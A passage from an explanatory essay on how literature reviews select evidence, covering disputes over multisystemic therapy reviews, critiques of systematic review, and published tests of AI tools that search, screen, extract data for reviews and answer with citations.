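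Littell also traced one trial through the reviews that cited it. In 1987 researchers had randomly assigned 43 families with an abused or neglected child to multisystemic therapy or parent training, and reported on the 33 that finished. Of 30 possible comparisons, five favoured the therapy, two favoured parent training, 22 showed no difference, and the researchers did not report one. Thirteen reviews described the results, and 11 of them somewhere summed up the trial in a single positive statement or number. One review gave an effect size of 1.32, which would put the average family on the therapy ahead of about 90% of those given parent training. An expert on effect sizes could get close to that figure only by leaving out the non-significant results and assuming that all the significant ones favoured the therapy.

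Most of the reviewers wrote nothing false, since the therapy did improve relations between parents and children, as the trial reported. But they had selected from one trial's results, as the migraine specialist selected from 20 trials. Counting cited and uncited trials, as Gøtzsche did, would not detect this, because the trial is in the reference list.

Littell had chosen mainly the better-known reviews, so her counts may not apply to the rest. She also had a view of her own to defend, although the tracing does not depend on it. Independent reviews were about as favourable to the therapy as those by its developers, with 9% and 7% respectively mentioning negative or null findings in their conclusions. Reviewers often cited earlier reviews for the claim that the therapy worked, which may be how independent reviewers came to share the developers' opinion.

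### The developers' reply

Scott Henggeler and three other developers of the therapy replied to Littell in *Methodological critique and meta-analysis as Trojan horse* (Henggeler, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2006). They argued mainly that a trial is not a fair test of the therapy if it lacks fidelity, meaning that therapists do not follow the model faithfully. Littell (2006) quotes this argument in *The Case for Multisystemic Therapy* in order to dispute it. The developers thought she had ignored fidelity, along with differences between sites and between early trials, which they supervised themselves, and later ones in ordinary services. They believed the therapy had done badly in a large trial in Ontario partly because some sites had delivered it poorly.

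Littell accepts that fidelity matters in principle but objects to how the developers measured it. Their questionnaire asked families whether "the sessions were lively and energetic", which could be true of any good therapist's sessions. The scores did not predict outcomes in Ontario, where the government had paid at least $250,000 for licences, training and advice. After a year, courts had convicted 47% of the young people on the therapy and 42% of the others, a difference that was not significant. The meta-analysis that showed the early trials doing better had included the effect size of 1.32, which looks impossible.

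The developers also had a financial interest, since they held shares in the company that licenses the therapy. The company charged about $400 to $550 per young person and served about 10,000 families a year. This does not make their argument wrong, but poor fidelity is a convincing explanation for a failure only if someone measures fidelity before the results are in. Otherwise it can excuse any failure, much as small differences in method can excuse a failed replication in psychology.

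*Multisystemic Therapy® for social, emotional, and behavioural problems in youth* (Littell, Pigott and colleagues, 2021) updated the review to cover 23 trials and 3,987 families. The Campbell Collaboration's summary reports that the therapy reduced arrests or convictions and kept more young people at home in the United States, but not in other countries. This is much more favourable to the therapy than the 2005 result. It suggests that the dispute was partly about what "works" means, because American families in the comparison groups got few services while families elsewhere got more. The Canadian Child Welfare Research Portal's *Study raises doubts about multisystemic therapy* gives the same explanation for a Swedish trial that found no benefit.

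Local services may not explain the difference, because the developers ran 13 of the 16 American trials and none of the foreign ones. The developers' trials had higher risks of bias, and 22 of the 23 trials had a high risk on at least one count. The review still found a pattern that a handful of favourable citations would have hidden. *Functional Family Therapy for families of youth (age 11–18) with behaviour problems* (Littell, Pigott and colleagues, 2023), by much the same team, also found no consistent benefits or harms from another well-regarded family programme.

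### What Works bodies in 2025 and 2026

Officials who want to know whether to buy multisystemic therapy can get quite different answers. Blueprints, an American register of programmes, rated it "Model Plus" in August 2025. The College of Policing, which sets standards for the police in England and Wales, reports in *Multisystemic therapy* that the studies overall show no reduction in crime. In June 2025 its page still cited the 2005 version of Littell's review. By contrast, the Youth Endowment Fund (2022), a British body concerned with youth violence, excludes reviews that are more than ten years old or have since been updated.

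Bodies also differ in which trials they count. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Multisystemic Therapy (MST)* (2020) accepted seven trials as well conducted, three of which had found large, significant reductions in crime. If the therapy had no effect anywhere and each trial had a 2.5% chance of a false positive in its favour, three or more of the seven would find a benefit about once in 2,000 times. Trials that measure several kinds of crime have a higher chance of a false positive, but the therapy probably does help in some places. A body will recommend it if the criterion is that good trials have found a benefit, but may not if the criterion is that the average trial did.

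Funding for the bodies that produce these reviews has become less secure in the United States. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of the research contracts of the Institute of Education Sciences, the part of the US Department of Education that runs the What Works Clearinghouse, and in March it laid off most of the institute's staff. Not every American body has faced the same cuts. The Title IV-E Prevention Services Clearinghouse's *Multisystemic Therapy*, a federal entry for child welfare agencies, was still online in June 2026. In Britain, by contrast, the Wellcome charity and the government's research council for social science pledged tens of millions of pounds in September 2024, to be spent over several years on faster reviews for policymakers.

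### Hammersley and Pawson

Some critics think the method itself is wrong for social research. Martyn Hammersley, a British sociologist of education, argued this in 2001, while ministers were promoting systematic reviews of teaching. He objected to the assumption that a reviewer who follows explicit procedures is less biased than one who relies on judgement. He argued that reviewers still have to decide whether a study is valid and what it means, which takes tacit knowledge gained from working in the field. In his view, a good reviewer thinks about how studies bear on one another and does not simply add up their findings.

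The agreement studies support Hammersley on the first point, since raters using Cochrane's tools on the same trials often disagreed. They do not show that unaided judgement does better, and the test of GRADE on research students suggests that unaided judgement produces less agreement. Hammersley is right that rules do not remove judgement, but rules can make people's judgements more alike and leave a record of them.

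Ray Pawson, a sociologist at the University of Leeds, thinks that reviewers ask the wrong question and should ask what works for whom, in what circumstances, and why. He treats a programme as a theory about how people will react to what it offers them. The theory may hold for some people in some circumstances and fail for others, so an average over all of them is of little use to a policymaker.

In his alternative, the realist review, the reviewer writes down the programme's theory and looks for studies that test each part of it. The search is purposive, meaning that the reviewer picks studies for what they can add to the explanation. These studies may come from a quite different programme that relies on the same idea. The search stops when further studies no longer change the explanation.

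Scared Straight shows the appeal of realist review. The program's theory is that frightening teenagers with prison visits improves their attitudes, and that better attitudes keep them out of crime. In a California trial, the teenagers who visited prison had better attitudes than the control group on all eight measures, but 81% of them were arrested within a year, compared with 67% of the control group. The theory seems to fail at the second step. Petrosino and colleagues concede that the trials were not designed to explain why the visits did harm, and a realist reviewer would look for that explanation elsewhere.

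### Greenhalgh and the ranking of reviews

The best-known recent attack on narrative reviews came from medicine. *A survey of prevalence of narrative and systematic reviews* (Faggion, Bakas and Wasiak, 2017) examined a year of treatment reviews in five leading medical journals and counted 75 systematic reviews and 200 narrative ones. Of the narrative reviews, 126 described their search methods, but none described their methods for choosing studies, extracting data or judging quality. Little had changed in that respect in the thirty years since Mulrow's audit. Faggion and colleagues wanted journals to consider publishing only systematic reviews on clinical questions.

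Greenhalgh, Thorne and Malterud (2018), in *Time to challenge the spurious hierarchy of systematic over narrative reviews?*, rejected the ranking of systematic reviews above narrative ones. They argue that the two do different jobs. Systematic reviews summarise data on narrow questions, while narrative reviews deepen understanding through interpretation and criticism. *Informed wisdom trumps rigid rules when it comes to medical evidence*, in Science News, quotes them as saying that the label "systematic" sometimes lets a review "claim a more privileged position" than it deserves. Trisha Greenhalgh had earlier measured how little planned searches contributed to her own review of health services.

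The 2017 survey partly supports the critics. Of its 75 systematic reviews, 60 reported all four steps the survey covered, but two reported none, so the label "systematic review" does not guarantee that a paper reports these steps.

### Whether anyone can check the selection

Defenders reply that nobody can check a purposive selection for cherry-picking. Faggion and colleagues accept that all reviews can be biased, and that the specialists who write narrative reviews for leading journals probably do good work. But they argue that outsiders can audit a systematic review with tools such as AMSTAR, but not a review with no stated method. The migraine specialist could say he chose his six trials purposively because each one taught him something about the drug, and no reader could show otherwise.

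This seems right about the numbers, but it is weaker against Pawson, whose followers have since adopted standards. Gough (2013), in *Meta-narrative and realist reviews*, introduces publication standards for realist reviews and treats them as part of a broad family of systematic reviews. A realist reviewer could list every study she considered, give her reasons for dropping any, and deliberately look for cases that contradict her explanation. A reader could then check much of her work, though not whether she stopped searching at a convenient moment. *SANRA*, a scale for grading narrative reviews, is meant to raise their quality without turning them into systematic reviews, and it concedes that systematic reviews are better for specific questions.

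### When almost nothing qualifies

The two sides are easiest to compare where strict criteria leave reviewers with hardly any studies. One team in Littell's sample planned to use only randomised trials but relaxed the rule when it found that 7.4% of the studies qualified. Another team intended to do the same whenever trials were few. Littell calls this a slippery slope and prefers Cochrane's practice of publishing "empty" reviews, which report that no credible study exists. She argues that an empty review will not lead anyone to the wrong conclusion and shows where research is needed.

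Multisystemic therapy for abused children is a hard case for both sides. When Littell wrote, the only completed trial covered 33 families and left out those who had dropped out. A strict team could reasonably have excluded it and published an empty review, which would have been accurate but of little use to an agency that had to choose a treatment soon. Such an agency may also read "no evidence that it works" as "evidence that it does not work". The narrative reviewers, who had more freedom, gave the agency something to act on, but most exaggerated the trial's findings.

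Reviewers can avoid both outcomes by writing the fallback into the protocol. If fewer than five trials qualify, for example, they could admit studies that compare similar groups without random assignment, and initially rate that evidence as low certainty, as GRADE does. A team at the Washington State Institute for Public Policy used a similar rule in 2001. It gave randomised trials full weight, gave weaker comparisons three-quarters or half weight, and excluded the weakest. The weights are arbitrary, but they depend on a study's design, not its result.

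### Questions of effect and questions of interpretation

Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear whether the question is about effect or interpretation. "Do prison visits reduce reoffending?" is a question of effect. Each relevant study changes the estimate, so leaving some out can make the answer wrong. "Why might a frightened teenager go on to offend?" is a question of interpretation. A reader with three good ideas from three good studies may gain nothing from the thirtieth, so a reviewer who picks the most illuminating studies does little harm.

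Pawson's question is partly about interpretation and partly about effects. Why a programme works is a matter of interpretation, but whom it works for is a question of effect, and is harder to answer than whether it works on average. If researchers split a trial into two equal halves, the standard error of the difference in effect between the halves is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people. A reviewer who collects all the studies is better placed to answer that question than one who picks a few suggestive ones, but even with 23 trials, reviewers could not settle why multisystemic therapy did better in the United States.

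The problem is that reviews written for interpretation often also make claims about effects. Several of the 37 reviews that Littell examined were meant only to describe multisystemic therapy or explain its principles to practitioners, and did not claim to cover all the evidence. Littell found that reviews of this kind still described the therapy as effective.

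## Tests of AI tools that carry out steps of a review

Reviewers write down the steps of a systematic review as rules, so anyone can give those rules to a language model and test how well it follows them. Most tests have a model repeat one step of a finished review and compare its choices with those of the human reviewers, which serve as the reference standard. The people who built a tool often also test it, and they have little reason to publish a test that it failed.

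### Writing the search

Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026), in *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, break a review's question into its PICO parts and then build a PubMed query from them, much as a human searcher would. The team tested its own pipeline on 81 published reviews. Average recall, the share of a review's included studies that its query retrieved, was 0.87. Sixty-two queries found every included study and three found none, so a reviewer with a single question cannot rely on the average.

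The test was also easier than real searching. The team reconstructed each question from the title and abstract of the finished review, whose authors already knew which studies they had included. The team also dropped reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 records.

How well an AI tool compares with human searchers depends on how well those people search. Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *PARIS*, describe TrialMind, a system that reached a recall of 0.71 to 0.83 on 100 published reviews, compared with 0.14 to 0.23 for queries written by people. Bramer's searches of just two databases found 93% of the included studies, so the human queries were probably poor.

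Models do much worse without a database to search. In a 2024 test that Cruz and colleagues cite, researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard to reproduce the reference lists of 11 reviews. None recovered more than 13.7% of the references, and 28.6% of those GPT-4 gave did not exist.

### Screening and the wording of the criteria

The broadest recent test of screening is by Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*. They ran 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own review of how researchers use AI to automate literature reviews. Their search had returned 42,981 records, and their own decisions were the answer key. They scored the models by F₂, which combines recall and precision but gives recall more weight:

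F₂ = (5 × precision × recall) ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

A tool with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.5 scores 0.78. With the two figures swapped, it scores 0.55.

Zabaleta and Lin tried three versions of the instructions. The first asked only whether a paper used AI to automate part of a review. Adding the inclusion criteria raised the average F₂ by 17.0%, and adding the exclusion criteria brought the total gain to 28.8%. The gain varied a lot between models. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, went from 0.25 to 0.79, while a mid-sized Qwen3 model from Alibaba scored about 0.75 with or without the criteria. An earlier study that Cruz and colleagues cite also found that, across 18 models and three reviews, the reduction in one reviewer's work ranged from 33% to 93%, depending strongly on how the criteria were phrased.

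To raise recall, Zabaleta and Lin had two panels of models vote on each record and passed it to a human if either panel had enough votes in favour. On the hand-labelled records, this found every relevant paper and cut the reviewer's reading by about 90%. At a recall of 0.98, the reduction was only slightly larger, at about 94%. Finding the last 2% of relevant papers therefore meant reading about four more records in every hundred, which most reviewers should be willing to do.

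The perfect recall is weak evidence of how well the voting rule works on other papers, because the hand-labelled set contained at most 52 relevant papers and Zabaleta and Lin chose the rule because it had found all of them. When they applied it to the other 40,981 records, it rejected 36,816. They read 500 of the rejected records and found two relevant papers, or 0.4%. At that rate, the models rejected about 147 relevant papers and found 1,767, a recall of about 92%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two missed papers, and the true recall could be anywhere from about 77% to 99%.

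In full-text screening, Llama 3.3 found every relevant paper with a precision of 0.91, for an F₂ of 0.98. But 172 of the 200 hand-labelled papers were relevant, so a program that accepted everything would have had an F₂ of about 0.97.

### Runs with the same totals and different records

Commercial models did about as well as human screeners in a harder test by Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. The review mapped research on what people's gaze means to others, so screeners had to judge how a study treated gaze, not just whether it mentioned eyes. The lead reviewer screened 1,131 records, and four trained students split the same records among themselves. The team also ran GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models through their standard web interfaces. The answer key was the 316 papers that the lead reviewer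 judged eligible after reading them in full.

| Screener | Records kept for full reading | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 42.2% | 82.9% |
| Four students | 45.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, files of about 100 records | 43.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, same procedure again | 45.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4, ten records at a time | 44.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, files of about 100 | 56.7% | 83.9% |
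| Gemini 3, files of about 100 | 63.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3, all records at once | 59.0% | 66.1% |

How the team fed records to a model seems to have mattered more than which model it used. GPT-5.4's recall was about 16 points lower when it received all the records in one file. A reader who learns only that a review "used GPT-5.4 for screening" therefore knows little about how many studies the review missed.

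The two GPT-5.4 runs on files of 100 made different decisions on 94 records, although their results in the table look alike. Of these records, 29 were eligible papers; the first run alone kept 14 and the second alone kept 15. A team that runs the model once will miss some eligible papers by chance. A team that runs it several times could choose the run whose results it prefers, unless its protocol specifies which run to use.

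Running the same model twice is a poor substitute for a second screener, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If two screeners each missed about 17% of 316 papers independently, they would have nine or ten missed papers in common. The lead reviewer and the students had only six in common, whereas the two GPT-5.4 runs had 40. The lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 together missed nine papers, nearly as few as the two human screenings together, with almost the same amount of full-text reading.

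A model that screens papers well for one review may do badly on another. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata, 2026) tested 12 models on two software engineering reviews. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the original reviewers on 70% of the papers in one review and 83% in the other, while Llama 4 Scout agreed on 80% and 68%. Some models gave different answers on repeated runs even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Simple classifiers trained on 50 labelled papers did about as well. The models tested are now old, but a team using a newer one should probably still test it on a sample of its own records.

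### Extracting data

Models extract simple facts well and do much worse when they have to interpret a paper. Zabaleta and Lin had their 22 models extract six items from each of 888 papers. For items that can have several labels, they divided the number of labels that the model and the human both gave by the number of distinct labels that either gave. If the human gives "language model" and "active learning" and the model gives "language model" and "hand-written rules", the score is one-third. For free text, a second language model, calibrated on 100 papers, judged whether the model's answer meant the same as the human's.

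| Item | Measure | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Publication year | Accuracy | 0.97 |
| Scientific field | Overlap | 0.70 |
| Review stage automated | Overlap | 0.61 |
| Computational approach | Overlap | 0.37 |
| Evaluation results | Recall | 0.30 |
| Limitations | Recall | 0.25 |

For evaluation results, about 92% of what Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) extracted was correct, but it found only 1.2% of the evidence that the researchers had recorded, so its low recall did not come with obvious errors. This is an extreme form of the migraine specialist's problem.

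Zabaleta and Lin also used Llama 3.3 to take 1,000 papers through the whole process. The first screening kept 97.6% of the relevant papers. Thirty-three papers reached extraction, and the model extracted every item correctly for four of them.

These scores may understate how well AI tools extract data in general. Nobody measured how often a second person would have agreed with the first on "computational approach", and human raters often disagree on such judgements. Medical reviewers also mostly extract numbers, which are more like a publication year than a list of limitations. Zabaleta and Lin describe running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four of the items but give no scores from those runs. People also make extraction mistakes. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, cite research suggesting that about 15%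 of the data items in systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor.

### Whole reviews

Several systems now link the steps of a review. The best known is otto-SR, which Cao and colleagues described in a 2025 preprint. It used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction. Cruz and colleagues report that its recall in screening was 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for human reviewers, and that it rejected irrelevant records about as reliably as the humans did. Its developers also used it to reproduce and update the 12 Cochrane reviews in one issue.

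Otto-SR's developers ran this test themselves, and the size of the system's advantage depends on the human reviewers they chose for comparison. Pairs of volunteers on Cochrane Crowd had a recall of 97.5%, but on different records, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a careful pair of reviewers might well match otto-SR.

An AI tool can screen studies well and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Polzak and colleagues tested this final step separately in 2025 by giving 24 models the studies behind 100 published reviews and comparing the models' answers with the reviews' findings. The models tended to be overconfident, did worse as the text got longer, and were less sceptical of weak studies than the human reviewers had been. Larger models were not consistently better. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are out of date, but the test distinguishes misjudging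 a study from failing to find it, which an end-to-end score does not.

LUMEN, a 2026 system of 11 language-model agents, costs a median of $22.65 per review, according to its developers. An ordinary review costs about $141,000 in staff time, by one estimate. LUMEN's results pointed in the same direction as published meta-analyses on 13 outcomes. That is a lenient test, because an estimate can have the right direction and still be several times too large.

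Cruz and colleagues built PARIS to take a researcher from a question to a draft manuscript. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One agent directs 15 others and stops three times for a human decision. Before writing, the system gives the collected papers a quality score out of 100. Only another agent inside the system has judged its output so far. Cruz and colleagues report from their own audits that the system retrieved papers incompletely, that counts changed as they passed between agents, and that some of the human decisions went unrecorded or were left to the software. By their assessment, PARIS fully supports eight of the 27 PRISMA items and partly supports 11.

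One of the two PARIS test runs reviewed AI-assisted methods for systematic reviews. It collected 131 records and included 123. Zabaleta and Lin, reviewing much the same subject, ended up with 888 papers. The two teams' criteria may differ, but if they asked the same question, PARIS covered at most 14% of the evidence. The quality score could not have revealed this, because it rates only the papers that PARIS has collected.

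The human checkpoint did help in the other run, on chatbots and university students. The first set of papers included only one study from before 2023. After the researcher asked for improvements, the set included 19, and the score rose from 74.6 to 81.9.

### Errors in the answer key

Most of these tests count any disagreement with the human reviewers as the model's mistake, although human reviewers miss studies too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are relevant and a single human screener misses 13 of them because their abstracts are badly written. If a perfect model found all 100, the test would count those 13 as errors and put its precision at 87%. The test can also overrate a model, since one that missed only the same 13 records would get a recall of 100%.

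Otto-SR's developers ran into this problem with the Cochrane reviews, reporting a median of two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed. Figalová and colleagues could count a paper as eligible only if the lead reviewer, the students, or one of two selected model runs had kept it for full reading. Nobody read the full text of the 209 records that all four had rejected, so every recall figure in their table is probably somewhat too high. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of the 209, and on a second look, two of those should have gone on to full reading.

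One remedy is to recheck the records on which the model and the human screener disagree. In *CARF*, Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026) had an open-weight DeepSeek model screen records for their review of how researchers establish causes of death. One expert had already screened each record. The model disagreed with the human label on 11 of the 14 records that the team knew the experts had mislabelled. In a later round, an expert re-read 1,346 records on which the two disagreed, along with the model's reasoning, and changed the decision on 114 (8%).

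Having experts recheck only the records on which the human and the model disagreed is a good way to find human mistakes but an unfair way to score a model. Any change they make to the answer key favours the model, and errors that the human and the model share stay in it. For a fair score, someone would also have to recheck a random sample of the records on which they agreed, as Zabaleta and Lin did with their 500 rejected records.

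### Rules for using the tools

In November 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI (an evidence organisation based in Australia) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint position statement on AI. The central one of its four expectations for review authors, as Cochrane summarises it, is that they may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. A developer's test on a different review is weak proof of this, because results vary so much between reviews. Cochrane has also added a subheading to its reviews where authors disclose their use of AI.

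Authors can look for more detailed advice in RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence SynthEsis), guidance that reached its fourth version in March 2026. It sorts each use of AI into one of five categories:

1. Acceptable for use, with any limitations acknowledged.
2. Human verification required, which typically means that a person reads the whole output.
3. Requires validation within the review, meaning that the team tests the tool on its own material.
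4. Exploratory and supplementary use only.
5. Not acceptable.

Search agents such as Elicit and Undermind are acceptable for getting a sense of the literature, but RAISE says reviewers should not use them for formal retrieval. Protocols drafted with a chatbot need human verification. A product that combines several AI functions needs a separate assessment of each. This seems right, because the same models did well at screening and badly at extraction in SciLitBench.

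### CESAR

Cochrane is also running its own test. *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol, which draws on the platform trials that doctors used during the pandemic. The researchers compare several tools with one group of reviewers working without AI, and they can drop a weak tool or add a new one without starting again. In a conventional study, a tool might be out of use by the time the results were published.

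The plan covers 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The researchers allocate the tools at random and compare people alone, people with a tool, and the tool alone on abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. They time the work, repeat the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the answers change, and trace each error to check whether it would have altered a meta-analysis or a certainty rating.

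Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 tools that developers submitted. Gartlehner, who leads the study, discloses in his slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, that RTI International, one of his two institutions, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He reports no personal interest. Random allocation and thresholds fixed in advance limit what the stake could influence, but it would be better if the study's leader had no such connection.

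The researchers will drop a screening tool if its recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The second rule is strict only when there are many relevant studies. They would drop a tool that finds 450 of 500, because its upper limit is about 92%, but keep one that finds 45 of 50, which has the same 90% recall but an upper limit of about 96%. Review updates often add only a few studies, so they could keep a mediocre tool for some time.

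Cochrane hoped for interim analyses in mid-2026, but in its methods report that September it still expected the first findings later in the year.

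## Requiring AI answers to cover all the relevant evidence

Someone who asks an AI system whether the migraine drug works sees only the trials the system cites, and following its links will not reveal the ones it left out. *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a study of how models handle contradictory sources, points out that users see the chosen answer but not the conflict behind it. Models screen records fairly well when researchers give them written criteria, but an ordinary AI answer, like a narrative review, states no criteria, search or exclusions.

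### GopherCite and verified quotations

An early attempt to make AI answers checkable dealt with invented facts, not missing ones. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe GopherCite, a model that they trained at the AI company DeepMind to back its answers with quotations. It works in three steps:

1. The system sends the question to Google Search and retrieves the top pages.
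2. The model writes many candidate answers, each based on one page and accompanied by a quotation. Software forces the quotation to match the page word for word.
3. A second model, trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, scores the candidates, and the system shows the user the best one.

Human raters judged 80% of the system's answers to a set of factual questions to be both plausible and supported by the quotation. The figure rose to 90% when the system declined to answer the third of the questions it was least sure about.

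Menick and colleagues also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The team warned that an accurate quotation can also be cherry-picked, for instance from a study whose results others could not replicate. They suggested that a second, adversarial system could look for evidence against the claim.

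Companies have since built search and citation into their main chatbots. Several also sell "deep research" modes, which run many searches and write a long report with sources.

### Audits of AI answers

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine commercial search and research systems in August 2025. They took 168 from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates. A language model split each answer into statements and labelled them as for, against or neutral. The team called an answer one-sided unless it had at least one statement for and one against. The table gives the results for the deep research modes, along with the share of relevant statements that none of a system's own sources supported.

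| System | One-sided answers to debate questions | Unsupported statements | Sources per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 12.5% | 18.3 |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 74.6% | 57.2 |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 97.5% | 7.7 |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 53.6% | 33.2 |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 90.2% | 3.6 |

An AI's answers can be well supported by its sources and still leave out relevant evidence. GPT-5's own sources supported seven-eighths of its relevant statements, but more than half of its answers to debate questions gave only one side.

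The definition of one-sidedness is lenient. GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements, and one dissenting statement was enough to keep a report from being classed as one-sided. By that standard, the migraine specialist, who cited one unfavourable trial among his six, would not be one-sided either. But the questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a system that lists reasons is answering what the user asked. GPT-5 also gave one-sided answers when the team asked it about the same debate from opposite sides, so each user was likely to get the side their question implied. The team checked its AI judge against human annotators on confidence and factual support, and found correlations of 0.72 and 0.62, but the main text reports no such check for the labels that decide whether an answer is one-sided.

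An AI answer can be one-sided because the search missed relevant evidence or because the model left out evidence the search found. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, isolated the second cause by giving models the search results, about nine for each of 458 questions. Human annotators had labelled 115 of these questions as having sources with conflicting opinions or findings, for example on whether fasting helps people with diabetes. A good answer to these had to describe the disagreement neutrally. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 36.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 73.3% when it first had to name the type of conflict, and 87.9% when the researchers told it the type. The model graded its own answers, but its grades matched people's on 89% of a sample. Much of the one-sidedness therefore seems to arise when the model writes the answer, and changing its instructions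 can reduce it.

Searching can also distort the evidence an AI reads. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, took 200 questions from published systematic reviews, along with a fixed pool of 3,169 studies, and scored each study from −1 to 1 by the direction of its result. Two open-weight models searched the pool in four rounds. The average score of the studies they read differed from that of the whole pool by 0.17, and it shifted by 0.24 depending on whether supporting or opposing studies came first in the search results. In a second test, a public research agent searched documents on 36 debate questions, and the evidence it read pointed the wrong way, or wrongly looked neutral or decisive, 49% of the time. Early results also changed the agent's later queries, which differed by the fourth search in 64% of paired runs that had started identically.

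An agent may also stop searching too soon. *DRNOISE* (2026) reports a test in which researchers added one plausible document with a wrong answer to the collection an agent was searching. Accuracy fell by 48 percentage points for an agent using GPT-5.4, and false answers were associated with shorter searches and fewer records read. Each question had a right answer, so the test does not show how agents treat a real scientific dispute.

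An AI agent may leave out evidence it has read. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compares what seven models retrieved in 24 cases with what their reports contained. The best model, Qwen3.8 Max, included 65.6% of the knowledge it had retrieved. Some of the omissions may have been sensible editing, but the percentage doesn't separate these from the omission of a relevant trial.

Coverage also varies between products. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes repeated runs of the same request for research articles, in which Claude cited 23 clinical medicine papers and ChatGPT cited eight. It concludes that a single report captures only a fraction of the relevant literature. In *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, specialists tested four tools and found that they cited landmark papers inconsistently. The specialists then supplied a list of essential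 papers themselves, which works only for users who already know the field.

### A test for slant

The human citation studies suggest a stricter test than looking for one dissenting statement. An evaluator takes a question with a known list of trials, counts the favourable ones, and asks how often a random selection would look as lopsided as the answer's references. With N trials, F of them favourable, and n cited, the chance that a random selection includes exactly j favourable trials is:

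C(F, j) × C(N − F, n − j) ÷ C(N, n)

For the migraine drug, N is 20, F is 8 and n is 6. There are 38,760 ways to choose six trials from 20. Of these, 672 include exactly five favourable trials and 28 include six, so 700 selections, or 1.8%, are at least as lopsided as the specialist's.

This proves little about a single answer. Among 1,000 even-handed answers, about 18 would be as lopsided as this one. A preference for recent trials could also produce the slant, as with the pneumococcal vaccine reviews.

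The test becomes useful when the evaluator adds up many answers. A random selection of six migraine trials includes 2.4 favourable ones on average, with a variance of 1.06. It would include three or more 46% of the time, so one answer that cites three is not a reason to object. But a system that averages three across 50 such questions has cited 150 favourable trials, where a fair selection would have about 120. The standard deviation of the total is √(50 × 1.06), or 7.3, so the excess is about four standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an excess that large less than once in 10,000 times.

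Adding up the differences also avoids the weakness in Gøtzsche's sign test, because when selection is random, the difference between the actual and expected number of favourable trials always averages zero.

Evaluators should ask about different trials, or one famous trial could skew dozens of answers. They should also ask each question in two versions, one worded in favor of the treatment and one against it, and total the results for each version separately. Otherwise, if a system follows the user's wording, as GPT-5 apparently did, its slants in the two directions would cancel out. Passing the test doesn't show good coverage, because a system that cited one random trial per answer would pass.

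Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, compared the papers AI models choose to cite with random selection. Eleven models from three companies each chose up to ten papers from random panels of 30. The researchers made up the author names, reassigned the years, and hid the journals and citation counts, so the models could judge the papers only by their titles and abstracts. All 11 concentrated their choices sharply on a narrow set of papers. The study did not test whether models also prefer trials with favourable results, and that idea is so far an inference from how human authors cite.

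### What a coverage rule must specify

If a company promises that its answers "consider all the relevant evidence" but doesn't define "relevant," nobody can check whether it has kept the promise. A rule that an evaluator can check needs six parts.

The first question is who sets the inclusion criteria. If the answering system sets them, it can choose criteria that exclude trials that contradict its answer. Evaluators testing a system can use the criteria from a published systematic review. For everyday medical questions, a public body could publish standing criteria. This seems better than asking users to set them, since few could judge what minimum dose a trial should have used.

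The criteria should also be final before the search begins. Software can enforce this more strictly than a register can for human reviewers, by withholding results until the system has saved its criteria. The protection is incomplete because a model may have learned about the trials in training, much as an expert remembers them. *Patient-Specific Implant Design*, a systematic review in which AI systems did the screening and data extraction, shows the procedure is workable. The review committed to a protocol before retrieval and dated every deviation. It also used a second AI assessor from another company, but concedes that such additions "measure the problem rather than remove it".

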